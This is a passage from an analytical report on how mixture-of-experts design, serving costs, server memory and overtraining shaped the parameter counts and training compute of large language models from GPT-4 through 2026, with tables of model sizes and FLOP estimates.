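| Ludziejewski and colleagues: 32 full-sized experts, one active | about 5e20 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
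| Tian and colleagues: 3.1% of experts active, small experts | about 1e21 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 13 |
| Krajewski and colleagues: 64 times as many expert weights as each token uses, best expert size | below 1e20 | 20 | not stated | over 40 |

The estimates for 1e25 FLOP differ by a factor of nine. Differences in design explain some of this. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier laws and finds none that covers active parameters, training text and expert size together, so each depends on choices that its equation leaves out. The growth of the saving with scale also depends on small differences between fitted curves. In Ludziejewski and colleagues' law, the part of the loss that training can still remove is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.098 for a 32-expert model and −0.094 for a dense one. The saving grows only because these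 exponents differ, and a 4% error in the dense model's exponent would be enough to remove the growth.

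## What does each kind of parameter cost when a model is served?

Idle experts add nothing to training FLOP, which is why the scaling laws favour having many of them. They start to cost money when a developer serves the model (runs it to answer users' requests), because the chips have to keep every expert in memory in case the next token is routed to it.

### How a group of chips produces a token

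Each chip's processor has a limited amount of fast memory beside it, 80 GB on an H100. A large model's weights don't fit on one chip, so the operator spreads them over several. The chips first process the whole prompt in one pass through the layers, handling its tokens in parallel. They then generate the answer one token at a time, with a pass for each, because each new token depends on the one before.

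During a pass, each chip copies its share of the weights from fast memory to the processor. It also reads the cache, the lists of numbers that attention keeps for every earlier token in a conversation. The processor does the multiplications, and the chips exchange partial results, which in an MoE model means sending tokens to the chips that hold their experts. Reading and multiplying overlap, so the slower of the two sets the pace. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, wrote down both times in a lecture for Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (2026). If *B* is the number of users the chips serve in the same pass (the batch), then, at two operations per active parameter,

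arithmetic time = 2 × B × active parameters ÷ arithmetic speed

memory time = (size of all weights + B × size of one user's cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

Each pass produces one token per user. Every extra user adds arithmetic, but the chips read the weights only once per pass, so a larger batch spreads that reading over more users.

The second formula uses the size of all the weights because a large batch needs nearly every expert. A small batch does not. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, assumes that tokens pick experts at random and estimates the share of expert weights that a pass has to read as 1 − (1 − 1/s)^B, where *s* is the number of experts divided by the number each token uses. For DeepSeek-V3 *s* is 32, and for the leaked GPT-4 design it is 8. At one byte per parameter, the chips read the following amount of weights for each token they generate:

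| Users per pass | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4 (leaked design) | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 GB | 280 GB | 405 GB |
| 32 | 14 GB | 56 GB | 13 GB |
| 1,000 | 0.7 GB | 1.8 GB | 0.4 GB |
| Operations per token, for any batch | 74 billion | 560 billion | 810 billion |

With one user, V3 needs one-eleventh as much memory traffic per token as Llama. At 32 users the two are about level, and at 1,000 V3 needs 1.7 times as much, because its total parameters now determine the traffic. V3 does one-eleventh as much arithmetic at every batch size, but the operator benefits from this only if the batch is large enough that memory traffic doesn't limit the processors' speed.

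The formulas also give the batch size at which the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. An H100 can do 2e15 8-bit operations and read 3.3e12 bytes per second, so for a dense model at one byte per parameter, that batch size is about 300 users, ignoring their caches. For an MoE model, it is multiplied by the ratio of total to active parameters, which makes it about 1,900 for the leaked GPT-4 design and 5,500 for V3. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) also concludes that an MoE model needs significantly more simultaneous users than a dense one to spread out the time spent loading its weights.

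DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer DeepSeek model, costs far less per token when many requests share the hardware. It has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones. In May 2026, SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* tested it on a GB200 rack, which joins 72 Nvidia chips with very fast links. A million tokens, counting prompt and answer together, cost $18.72 with one request at a time and $0.07 with 4,096 at once. Speed fell from 74 tokens per second for the single request to 15 for each of the 4,096.

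A single user can also run an MoE model without a data centre. Zhao and colleagues report that a server costing about $10,000, with one consumer graphics card, runs the complete V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second. With only one user to serve, the server can keep all the parameters in cheap, slow memory, and its speed depends on the small share that each token uses.

### Three models on three machines

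The table below applies the formulas to a server with eight H100s, a server with eight H200s (the same processor with more and faster memory) and a GB200 rack. Each cell gives the number of machines needed to hold the weights at one byte per parameter, the memory left over, and the time to read all the weights once. If a model needs several servers, each holds some of the layers and a token passes through them in turn.

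| | 8 H100s | 8 H200s | GB200 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast memory | 640 GB | 1,128 GB | 13.8 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 26 TB/s | 38 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 GB) | 2 servers, 609 GB, 25 ms | 1 server, 457 GB, 17 ms | 1 rack, 13.2 TB, 1.2 ms |
| GPT-4 as leaked (1,800 GB) | 3 servers, 120 GB, 68 ms | 2 servers, 456 GB, 47 ms | 1 rack, 12.0 TB, 3.1 ms |
| Llama 3.1 405B (405 GB) | 1 server, 235 GB, 15 ms | 1 server, 723 GB, 11 ms | 1 rack, 13.4 TB, 0.7 ms |

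V3 is 31 GB too large to fit on one H100 server. The leaked GPT-4 design fits on three, but with little room for users' caches. A token would take at least 68 milliseconds to pass through the three servers, which limits each user to about 15 tokens per second. On the rack, the limit set by the time it takes to read the weights is above 300 tokens per second.

The leftover memory limits the batch size. A conversation of 5,000 tokens needs about 0.35 GB of cache in V3 and 2.6 GB in Llama, so one H200 server can hold at most 1,300 V3 conversations or 280 Llama ones. A rack can hold about 37,000 V3 conversations. V3's small cache makes room for the large batches that its many experts require, and *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) credits this combination with raising throughput. Even so, one H200 server can't hold the roughly 3,800 V3 conversations at which, given its faster memory,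 the arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights.

Patel and Wong used the same reasoning in 2023 to argue that eight H100s could not serve a dense trillion-parameter model at 33 tokens per second, a speed that suits someone who reads 1,000 words a minute. The average reader, at about 250 words a minute, needs only 8.3 tokens per second. At one byte per parameter, eight H100s could read a trillion weights 26 times per second. Patel and Wong assume that the cache and other overheads take as much bandwidth as the weights, which halves the rate to 13 tokens per second. That is fast enough for the average reader but not for the fastest, although the weights wouldn't fit in the memory of eight H100s. Patel and Wong put the practical limit for such a server at around 300 billion parameters. They also calculate that at 20 tokens per second a trillion-parameter model would use less than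 5% of the chips' arithmetic speed, so each answer would be very expensive.

An operator could add chips, though. Erdil finds that when the operator can use any number of chips, the best achievable speed of a dense model falls roughly with the square root of its size. A commercial provider reached 400 tokens per second with an 8-billion-parameter model, so by this rule a dense model with a trillion parameters could reach about 36. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model he checked had 540 billion parameters, but it suggests that cost was a bigger obstacle than keeping up with reading speed.

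### DeepSeek's servers over one day

DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of serving V3 and its reasoning model R1, starting at noon Beijing time on 27 February 2025. The Decoder reports that the models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. The system reused results stored from earlier requests for 56.3% of the input.

According to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*, DeepSeek put the day's cost at $87,072, assuming a rent of $2 per H800 hour, and its theoretical revenue at $562,027. The widely quoted profit margin of 545% comes from these figures and is profit divided by cost. The revenue figure applies R1's prices to every token. DeepSeek said its real revenue was "substantially lower" because it charged for only some of its services. The cost covers only chip rental, not staff, research or training.

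The throughput figures are more useful for comparing designs. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* repeats DeepSeek's numbers for a server of eight H800s, which handled about 73,700 input tokens per second (including those found in storage) or generated about 14,800 output tokens per second. At $16 per server-hour, input tokens cost $0.06 per million and output tokens cost $0.30 per million. The figures are consistent with one another. At those rates, the day's tokens would have kept about 227 servers busy, at a total cost of $87,000 a day.

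Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so a server generating 14,800 tokens per second was working on about 700 conversations at once. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the smallest unit DeepSeek uses for generation as 40 servers, or 320 chips. If those servers were equally busy, one unit served about 28,000 conversations at once, roughly five times the number at which V3's arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. DeepSeek could do this only because it had very many users.

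Other teams have reached similar speeds. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second per server on 96 H100s, with prompts of about 2,000 tokens. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, later reported 2,200 tokens per second per H200, or 17,600 for a server of eight. The test conditions differ too much to rank the three results, but the other two make DeepSeek's figures credible.

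### Did server memory cap total parameters?

Vladimir Nesov, who writes online about AI hardware, argues that server memory limited the total parameters of frontier models in 2024 more than training FLOP did. He considers scale-up systems, which are groups of chips with links fast enough to work as one machine. For the H100 and H200, each group had eight chips. He assumes that developers store weights at half a byte each, split the fast memory evenly between weights and caches, and want to give each user up to 80 tokens per second. He also assumes that the model produces about three tokens per pass, because an add-on that uses little compute predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them together.

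Under these assumptions, a pass may take at most 37.5 milliseconds. Reading the whole memory of an H100 takes 20 milliseconds by his figures. A request that passes through *N* servers in turn waits while each one reads its weights, which takes half of those 20 milliseconds, and spends another half in total on the caches. Hence

(N + 1) ÷ 2 × 20 ms ≤ 37.5 ms

which allows two servers, holding 1.3 trillion parameters between them. The H200's larger memory takes longer to read, so only one H200 server fits within the limit, with 1.1 trillion parameters. Two GB200 racks can hold 27 trillion.

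Nesov compares these limits with what developers had the compute to train. He estimates that a training cluster of early 2024, with about 32,000 H100s, could do 2e26 FLOP in three months. Under his scaling assumptions, the best model to train with that much compute, if one-eighth of its parameters were active, would have 530 billion active and 4.2 trillion total parameters. That is more than three times what the servers could handle at his target speed, so developers had to build smaller models until the racks became widely available in 2025.

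DeepSeek's later choices fit this account. From V3 to V4-Pro, total parameters rose 2.4-fold and active parameters by only a third, as expected of a developer with limited compute and newly abundant memory. SemiAnalysis compared the GB200 rack with the GB300, which has 50% more memory per chip but the same memory bandwidth. At 27 tokens per second per user, each GB300 chip produced 2.83 times as many tokens as a GB200 chip. SemiAnalysis attributes this mainly to the extra memory, which allows larger batches, although the newer chip is also 50% faster at 4-bit arithmetic. Below about 20 tokens per second, the two racks cost almost the same per token.

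Nesov's limit depends heavily on the speed he requires. If users accept 20 tokens per second, about the speed DeepSeek's users got, his formula allows 14 H100 servers and about 9 trillion parameters. Without the threefold gain from speculative decoding, it allows four servers and 2.6 trillion parameters. In both cases, memory would have allowed a model larger than GPT-4 in 2024 if it ran at that speed.

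Nesov also assumes that each layer's experts stay within one fast-linked group, but DeepSeek spreads them over 40 servers connected by an ordinary data-centre network. He recognises this exception and doubts that the largest models could copy it. Zhao and colleagues calculate that such a network limits V3 to 67 tokens per second per user, compared with a theoretical 1,200 on a GB200 rack.

Erdil goes further and says that memory capacity rarely limits efficient serving on Nvidia chips. Reading all 80 GB of an H100 takes 24 milliseconds, so above 41 tokens per second a chip can't read its whole memory for every token, and an operator runs short of bandwidth before running short of space. In his model of serving costs, which assumes $2 per H100-hour and the same token-guessing method, the most attractive set-ups are:

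| | Chips | Users per batch | Tokens per second per user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (leaked design, 2 bytes per weight) | 100 | 213 | 61 | $4.53 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (1 byte) | 8 | 58 | 61 | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (1 byte) | 54 | 247 | 116 | $1.10 |

The leaked GPT-4 design does less arithmetic per token than Llama but costs more than three times as much to serve. Part of the difference comes from assuming two bytes per weight, and much of the rest presumably comes from reading 1.8 trillion parameters for a batch of only 213 users. Models with many total parameters were therefore expensive, but not impossible, to serve quickly on H100s.

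Server memory was probably a strong reason to keep total parameter counts down in 2024, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Erdil's price-based guesses of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are well below even Nesov's limit of 1.1 trillion. A limit on total parameters also doesn't restrict training FLOP, because a developer can train a model of the permitted size on more text.

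### One budget for training and serving

Sometimes a developer has good reason to do exactly that, even without a memory limit. The arithmetic over a model's lifetime is

total FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens + 2 × active parameters × served tokens

where served tokens include both prompts and answers. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fix the loss that a dense model has to reach and look for the size and amount of training text that minimise this total. In other words, they work out how much overtraining is worthwhile.

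One of their examples is a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. They recommend a model of 13.6 billion parameters trained on 2.84 times as much text. The rest of the table follows from the scaling law they use:

| | Compute-optimal training | Lowest total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 13.6 billion |
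| Training tokens | 1.55 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Training FLOP | 2.8e23 | 3.6e23 |
| Serving FLOP | 6.0e23 | 2.7e23 |
| Total FLOP | 8.8e23 | 6.3e23 |

The better plan saves 28% overall. Its model is less than half the size but takes 29% more computation to train. A developer expecting heavy use would therefore release smaller models while increasing training FLOP.

Serving can overtake pretraining in total compute within months, as DeepSeek's day of traffic shows. The service processed about 434 billion tokens that day, excluding stored input, which is 3.2e22 FLOP by the formula. At that rate, serving would match V3's pretraining FLOP in about 100 days. It would match the pretraining chip-hours in about two months, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train.

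Sardana and colleagues account for this inefficiency in a second calculation, which assumes 50% utilisation in training and in reading prompts but only 1% in generating answers. For a model with the quality of a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter one, serving 2 trillion tokens, the compute-optimal design takes 1.3% more FLOP than the best alternative but costs 36% more than the cheapest one. The 1% is too pessimistic for a busy MoE service. DeepSeek's 14,800 tokens per second per server use about 7% of the chips' peak 8-bit speed, counting only the arithmetic on weights, compared with 17% when it trained V3. A gap of two or three times still favours smaller models, but much less than the fiftyfold gap that Sardana and colleagues assumed.

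Idle experts in an MoE model add nothing to either term of the budget, so a developer can cut active parameters and make up some of the lost quality with more experts as well as more text. How far this can go is uncertain. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 dense models of up to 6 billion parameters on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the loss kept falling at every size as they added text. But at the high ratios it fell more slowly than a scaling law fitted only to ordinary runs would predict, so such laws overstate how much a heavily overtrained model gains from extra text.

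## Did frontier models become smaller after GPT-4?

Serving costs gave developers a good reason to build smaller models after GPT-4, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders have to infer them from prices and response speeds. Other developers do publish sizes. At the end of 2024, their models had far fewer total parameters than the 1.8 trillion reported for GPT-4, but by mid-2026 the largest had more. However, apart from the dense Llama 3.1 405B, none of their models has even half of the 280 billion active parameters reported for GPT-4.

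### Reading size from price and speed

Erdil based his December 2024 estimates on what customers could see when they sent short requests:

| | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second per user | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | — | 1.8 trillion (leaked) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | at most 55 | — |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | $10 | 100 to 150 | about 200 billion (Erdil) |
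| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 | about 400 billion (Erdil) |

Erdil then scaled the leaked GPT-4 design down to several sizes and used an internal Epoch AI model to estimate what each version would cost to run on H200 chips at $3 per chip-hour. Each version has a cost curve instead of a single cost because faster answers cost more per token. The full-size design could not comfortably exceed 100 tokens per second, so GPT-4o had to be much smaller. How much smaller depends on OpenAI's markup. He settled on about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or 225 billion parameters, which he rounded to 200 billion.

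The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker. Erdil conceded that a very well optimised system might serve the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price without losing money. He put Sonnet at 400 billion parameters because he assumed Anthropic charges well above cost, and because the model slowed down little on prompts of 100,000 tokens. The assumption about markup looks even more important in light of his 2025 serving-cost model, in which the leaked GPT-4 design produces 61 tokens per second on H100s for $4.53 per million tokens, less than a third of Sonnet's price. Sonnet could therefore have been as large as GPT-4 and still earned Anthropic a healthy margin.

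### Total or active parameters?

GPT-4o's price and speed fit a model with 200 billion total parameters, but they also fit one with 671 billion. Shrinking GPT-4 to an eighth of its size presumably reduces total and active parameters in proportion, to 225 billion and 35 billion. A sparser model can have many more total parameters with about the same number of active ones. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion total and 37 billion active. In Erdil's 2025 model of inference, it runs on H100s at 116 tokens per second for $1.10 per million tokens, which is within GPT-4o's speed range and far below its price.

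The method should be better at estimating active parameters, at least for a busy service, where large batches spread the cost of idle experts over many requests.

Models with known sizes offer a rough check on estimates of size from price. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, costs $15 per million output tokens according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. Using Sonnet's estimated total of 400 billion for K3 because their prices match would underestimate K3's total parameters by a factor of seven. If Sonnet had the same proportion of active parameters as GPT-4, it would have about 62 billion, which would underestimate K3's active parameters by a factor of 1.7.

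Part of that error comes from better chips and software, which made models of the same size cheaper to serve in 2026 than in 2024. Comparing models from the same year removes most of this effect, but not differences in markup. Mistral (2026) charges $2.10 per million output tokens for Mistral Large 4, which has 1.05 trillion total and 52 billion active parameters. Kimi K3 costs seven times as much but has only 2.7 times the total parameters and twice the active ones. Moonshot AI may also run its model on a more expensive set-up, but either way the prices exaggerate the difference in size about threefold.

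Speed is harder to distort through pricing, but it depends on the chips. Shivam (2026) reports in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* that Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion total and 55 billion active parameters and costs $3 per million tokens. Amazon says the model generates more than 400 tokens per second on its Trainium3 chips. That is at least 2.7 times GPT-4o's speed at less than a third of its price. Anyone who assumed that Ergo ran on H200s would conclude that it has well under 200 billion parameters. Amazon also offers some customers a mode that adds a specialised chip and raises the speed to 2,200 tokens per second without changing the model.

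Erdil's method was therefore more reliable in late 2024, when most operators still used eight-chip servers, than it would be now. It is reasonable to infer that GPT-4o has tens of billions of active parameters, but its total could be several times Erdil's estimate of 200 billion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price and speed are consistent with a wide range of active and total parameter counts.

### Models with published sizes

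The table below lists the leaked GPT-4 design for comparison, followed by models whose developers disclosed their sizes, in date order. The last column gives pretraining tokens per active parameter, which indicates how heavily the developer overtrained the model.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
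| GPT-4 (leaked) | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | 280 billion | 16% | 13 trillion | 46 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 28% | — | — |
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 141 billion | 39 billion | 28% | — | — |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 100% | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
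| Llama 4 Behemoth (never released) | April 2025 | about 2 trillion | 288 billion | 14% | — | — |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% | 15.5 trillion | 484 |
| Ling-1T | October 2025 | 1 trillion | 51 billion | 5.1% | 20 trillion | 392 |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6.1% | — | — |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | over 32 trillion | over 650 |
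| MAI-Base-1 | June 2026 | 962 billion | 34.7 billion | 3.6% | 33.6 trillion | 967 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | — | — |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | — | — |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 5.0% | — | — |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 5.0% | — | — |

The Mixtral row needs caution because its figures come from a wiki page, systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI*. The Mistral Large 4 row does too, because sources differ on its active parameters. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gave 49 billion when the preview came out on 6 October, while Mistral's documentation now gives 52 billion. The documentation is the better source, and the 6% difference hardly affects the comparison.

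Total parameters have risen since the end of 2024. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with a trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's next major version, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion. DeepSeek went from 671 billion to 1.6 trillion, according to *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026). Mistral went from 675 billion in Large 3 (Mistral, 2025) to 1.05 trillion. Only Kimi K3 exceeds GPT-4's reported total, and Moonshot AI released its weights on 27 July 2026, more than three years after GPT-4 came out. The company claims that Kimi K3 is the first open model in the three-trillion-parameter class (Lv, 2026).

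This comparison depends on the GPT-4 leak. If GPT-4 had a trillion parameters, as Semafor reported, then DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 4 and Ergo also have more parameters than it did.

Active parameters have grown much less. Every released MoE model in the table from DeepSeek-V3 onwards, except Kimi K3, has between 32 billion and 55 billion, a fifth to a ninth of GPT-4's reported count. Even Kimi K3 has less than half of the 220 billion in the lowest reading of the GPT-4 rumours, so active parameters have fallen whichever rumour is right. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, announced in April 2025, would have been an exception, with 288 billion active parameters out of nearly two trillion, almost the same as the leaked GPT-4 design.

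Total and active parameter counts diverged because developers added experts without increasing the number of active parameters. One example is A.X K2, a model built for the South Korean government's programme to develop domestic AI. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), it has 256 experts per layer, up from 192 in the previous version, but still has 33 billion active parameters.

These models are an imperfect guide to closed frontier models. In the tests that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 on Amazon's own software tasks and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 80.8, while Ergo, the best open model, scored 65.4. On another coding test, DeepSWE, two open models beat both closed models. The companies that publish sizes also tend to train with fewer chips. Mistral used 4,000 for about two months and Microsoft used 8,000, while OpenAI has hundreds of thousands.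 Other things equal, a company with a larger budget would choose a larger model, so the closed leaders may well have more active parameters than anything in the table except Llama 3.1 405B and Behemoth.

### Why the models shrank

Erdil's main explanation was the surge in demand after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. He argued that developers had previously tried to reach a given quality with as little training compute as possible, but that overtraining smaller models made sense once serving became a large part of their costs. Microsoft has since confirmed this motive for its own models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that the company tests new designs at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, which it considers close to compute-optimal, but trains its main models at 500 to 1,000 so that they are compact enough for heavy use. Microsoft's product page for *MAI Thinking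 1* advertises that the model's 35 billion active parameters give it "a serving cost that survives production".

Microsoft's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much overtraining matters. By the usual formula for training FLOP,

active parameters = √(training FLOP ÷ (6 × tokens per active parameter))

MAI-Base-1's main pretraining phase used 30 trillion tokens, or 865 per active parameter. If the same FLOP had been spent at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, the model would have had 72 billion to 102 billion active parameters instead of 34.7 billion. Overtraining therefore reduced its active parameter count by a factor of two to three.

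GPT-4 reportedly had eight times as many active parameters as MAI-Base-1. The formula splits that into a factor of 1.9, because Microsoft's main phase used less training FLOP, and a factor of 4.3, because it used far more tokens per active parameter. Overtraining accounts for a factor of 2.1 to 2.9 within the 4.3. The rest comes from the difference between GPT-4's 46 tokens per active parameter and the 100 to 200 that Microsoft considers best for a much sparser design. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on Ant Group's Ling-1T, supports this last part with experiments in which the best MoE model at any budget has fewer active parameters and more training text than the best dense one.

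Erdil also attributed the shift to smaller models to the adoption of the Chinchilla scaling laws, which call for more training tokens per parameter. This probably explains less of the change after GPT-4 than he suggested. GPT-3 had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, while GPT-4 had 46 per active parameter, according to leaked figures. That is slightly more than Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta sized to be compute-optimal. If the leak is right, OpenAI had already made most of the shift to higher token ratios by the time it trained GPT-4.

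Another of his reasons was distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. He thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably both distilled, though neither company had said so. But a model can have a low active parameter count without distillation. Microsoft reports that it used no outputs from other developers' models and no text written by language models in pretraining, and it still chose 35 billion active parameters.

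His remaining reasons concern reasoning models and synthetic data. A reasoning model may write ten tokens of working for every token the user sees, so a model that only keeps pace with a human reader is too slow, and a smaller one that generates tokens quickly and cheaply becomes more valuable. Generating synthetic data, which is text a model writes for training, takes compute, so a developer can use more compute on training without enlarging the model or using more tokens than is compute-optimal.

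All of these are reasons to cut the arithmetic per token, which depends on active parameters. Server memory also limited total parameters, which rose again as racks with more memory became available.

DeepSeek took overtraining further with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller companion to V4-Pro. DeepSeek pretrained both models on more than 32 trillion tokens. V4-Flash has 284 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones, so it was trained on over 2,400 tokens per active parameter, about 50 times GPT-4's reported ratio.

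### Scoring Erdil's forecast

Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking. He thought that the change in scaling laws could happen only once, that demand would grow more slowly than it had after ChatGPT, that very small models would eventually reach their limits however good their training data, and that better chips would favour larger models. He expected next-generation models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, "probably due in the first half of next year", to match GPT-4's size or slightly exceed it, and gave an 80% chance that most of them would have more parameters than GPT-4.

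OpenAI and Anthropic have not published parameter counts for those models, so outsiders cannot check the forecast as he stated it. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, probably counts in his favour because OpenAI called it the company's largest model for chat, but it is only one model, and his forecast was about most of them.

The published sizes show slower growth than he expected. He was comparing total parameters, and of the four 2025 models in the table, only Behemoth had more than GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion, and Meta never released it. Of the six from 2026, only Kimi K3 was larger. If GPT-4 had one trillion parameters instead, four of those six would be larger, though still a year later than he expected. Of all ten models, only Behemoth has more active parameters than GPT-4. He was right that the shrinkage would end, since total and active parameters both rose between major versions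 at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Mistral.

A second forecast is still open. Erdil gave about a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after the next generation first appeared, which end in 2028. He argued that 2024 chips could already serve a model with around 100 trillion parameters, but only at 10 to 20 tokens per second and about $3,000 per million output tokens. He thought this would make the model nearly as expensive as hiring a person, and that most customers would do better with a model of 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer.

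## Did the largest training runs grow after GPT-4?

The largest known training run grew to more than 20 times GPT-4's FLOP, though most of that growth came in a single jump in February 2025. Training FLOP grew much less for most leading models. OpenAI's runs probably grew up to GPT-4.5 and then shrank with GPT-5. Active parameters fell after GPT-4, but they don't measure training FLOP, because a developer can use a lot of computation on a small model by training it on more text.

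Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. The Grok 4 figure comes from a summary Epoch AI published around mid-2026. GPT-5 has no figure because Epoch AI concluded only that it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

| Model | Release | Training FLOP | Ratio to GPT-4 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 1 | Hardware and duration, from leaks |
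| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | 2.4 | Hardware and benchmark scores |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8e25 | 1.8 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6e25 | 1.7 | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | 1.8 | Parameters and tokens |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | 3.0e25 | 1.4 | Hardware and company statements |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | 22 | Hardware and company statements |
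| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4e25 | 3 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5e26 | 7 | Extrapolation from earlier Claude models |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5e26 | 24 | Not stated |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | — | Analysts' inference |

### The largest run to date

Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 2.4 times as many FLOP as GPT-4 at the end of 2023, and no known run exceeded it until xAI released Grok 3 fourteen months later, with nine times Gemini Ultra's FLOP. Epoch AI rates its Grok 3 estimate "high-precision" because it is based on the length of the run, the hardware and statements from xAI and Musk. Erdil's lower estimate of 3e26 FLOP, which he published with Epoch AI soon after the release, is compatible with it. He noted that xAI had described Grok 3 as a 10- to 15-fold scale-up over Grok 2, which used 3.0e25 FLOP, and that implies 3.0e26 to 4.5e26 FLOP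 for Grok 3.

A 22-fold increase in 23 months is fivefold growth per year. This is in line with the long-run trend, since a 2024 Epoch AI analysis found that the compute of frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at that rate gives 1e25 to 3e25 FLOP for March 2023 and 4e25 to 8e25 for December 2023, and the estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra fall within those ranges. Extrapolating from GPT-4 gives 2.5e26 to 3.8e26 for the end of 2024, when the largest known run was still Gemini Ultra's 5e25, five to eight times below the trend. Claims in December 2024 that the largest runs had stalled were therefore right about the known runs, but Grok 3 closed the gap two months later.

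The largest runs have since fallen behind the trend again, at least among those that outsiders can estimate. A year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run, with less than 10% more compute than Grok 3. Extending the same trend to July 2026 gives 2e27 to 4.5e27 FLOP, four to nine times Grok 4's compute.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, still reports fivefold growth a year since 2020. It gives a single rate for the top five models over the whole period, so one flat year at the end would hardly change it. It also reports a total increase of about 10,000-fold, which takes 5.7 years at that rate. If the trend began in early 2020, it would have reached that level in autumn 2025, so the fivefold rate probably describes growth up to about Grok 4 and not the year after.

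Developers may also have trained larger models in 2026 and disclosed too little for anyone to estimate them. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that the largest models of that year used about 1.3e27 FLOP of pretraining. He thinks Anthropic's Mythos 5 is probably one of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may be another. This would be about 60 times GPT-4's FLOP, or growth of about 3.5 times a year.

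Nesov has no disclosure from either company to support this. He assumes that a developer sizes its model optimally for its compute, which he estimates means about 120 training tokens per active parameter when one-eighth of the parameters are active. At 1.3e27 FLOP, that gives a model with 10 trillion total and 1.3 trillion active parameters, trained on about 160 trillion tokens. DeepSeek and Microsoft report training their 2026 models on about a fifth as many tokens. He points out that Mythos 5's price of $10 per million input tokens would cover the cost of serving such a model, but a smaller model sold at a higher margin could have the same price.

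### How to estimate FLOP when developers disclose nothing

*Estimation*, the documentation for Epoch AI's model database, describes three methods. Two are the calculations already applied to GPT-4, one from active parameters and tokens and the other from chips, time and utilisation. Epoch AI prefers the first when a developer has published enough to use it.

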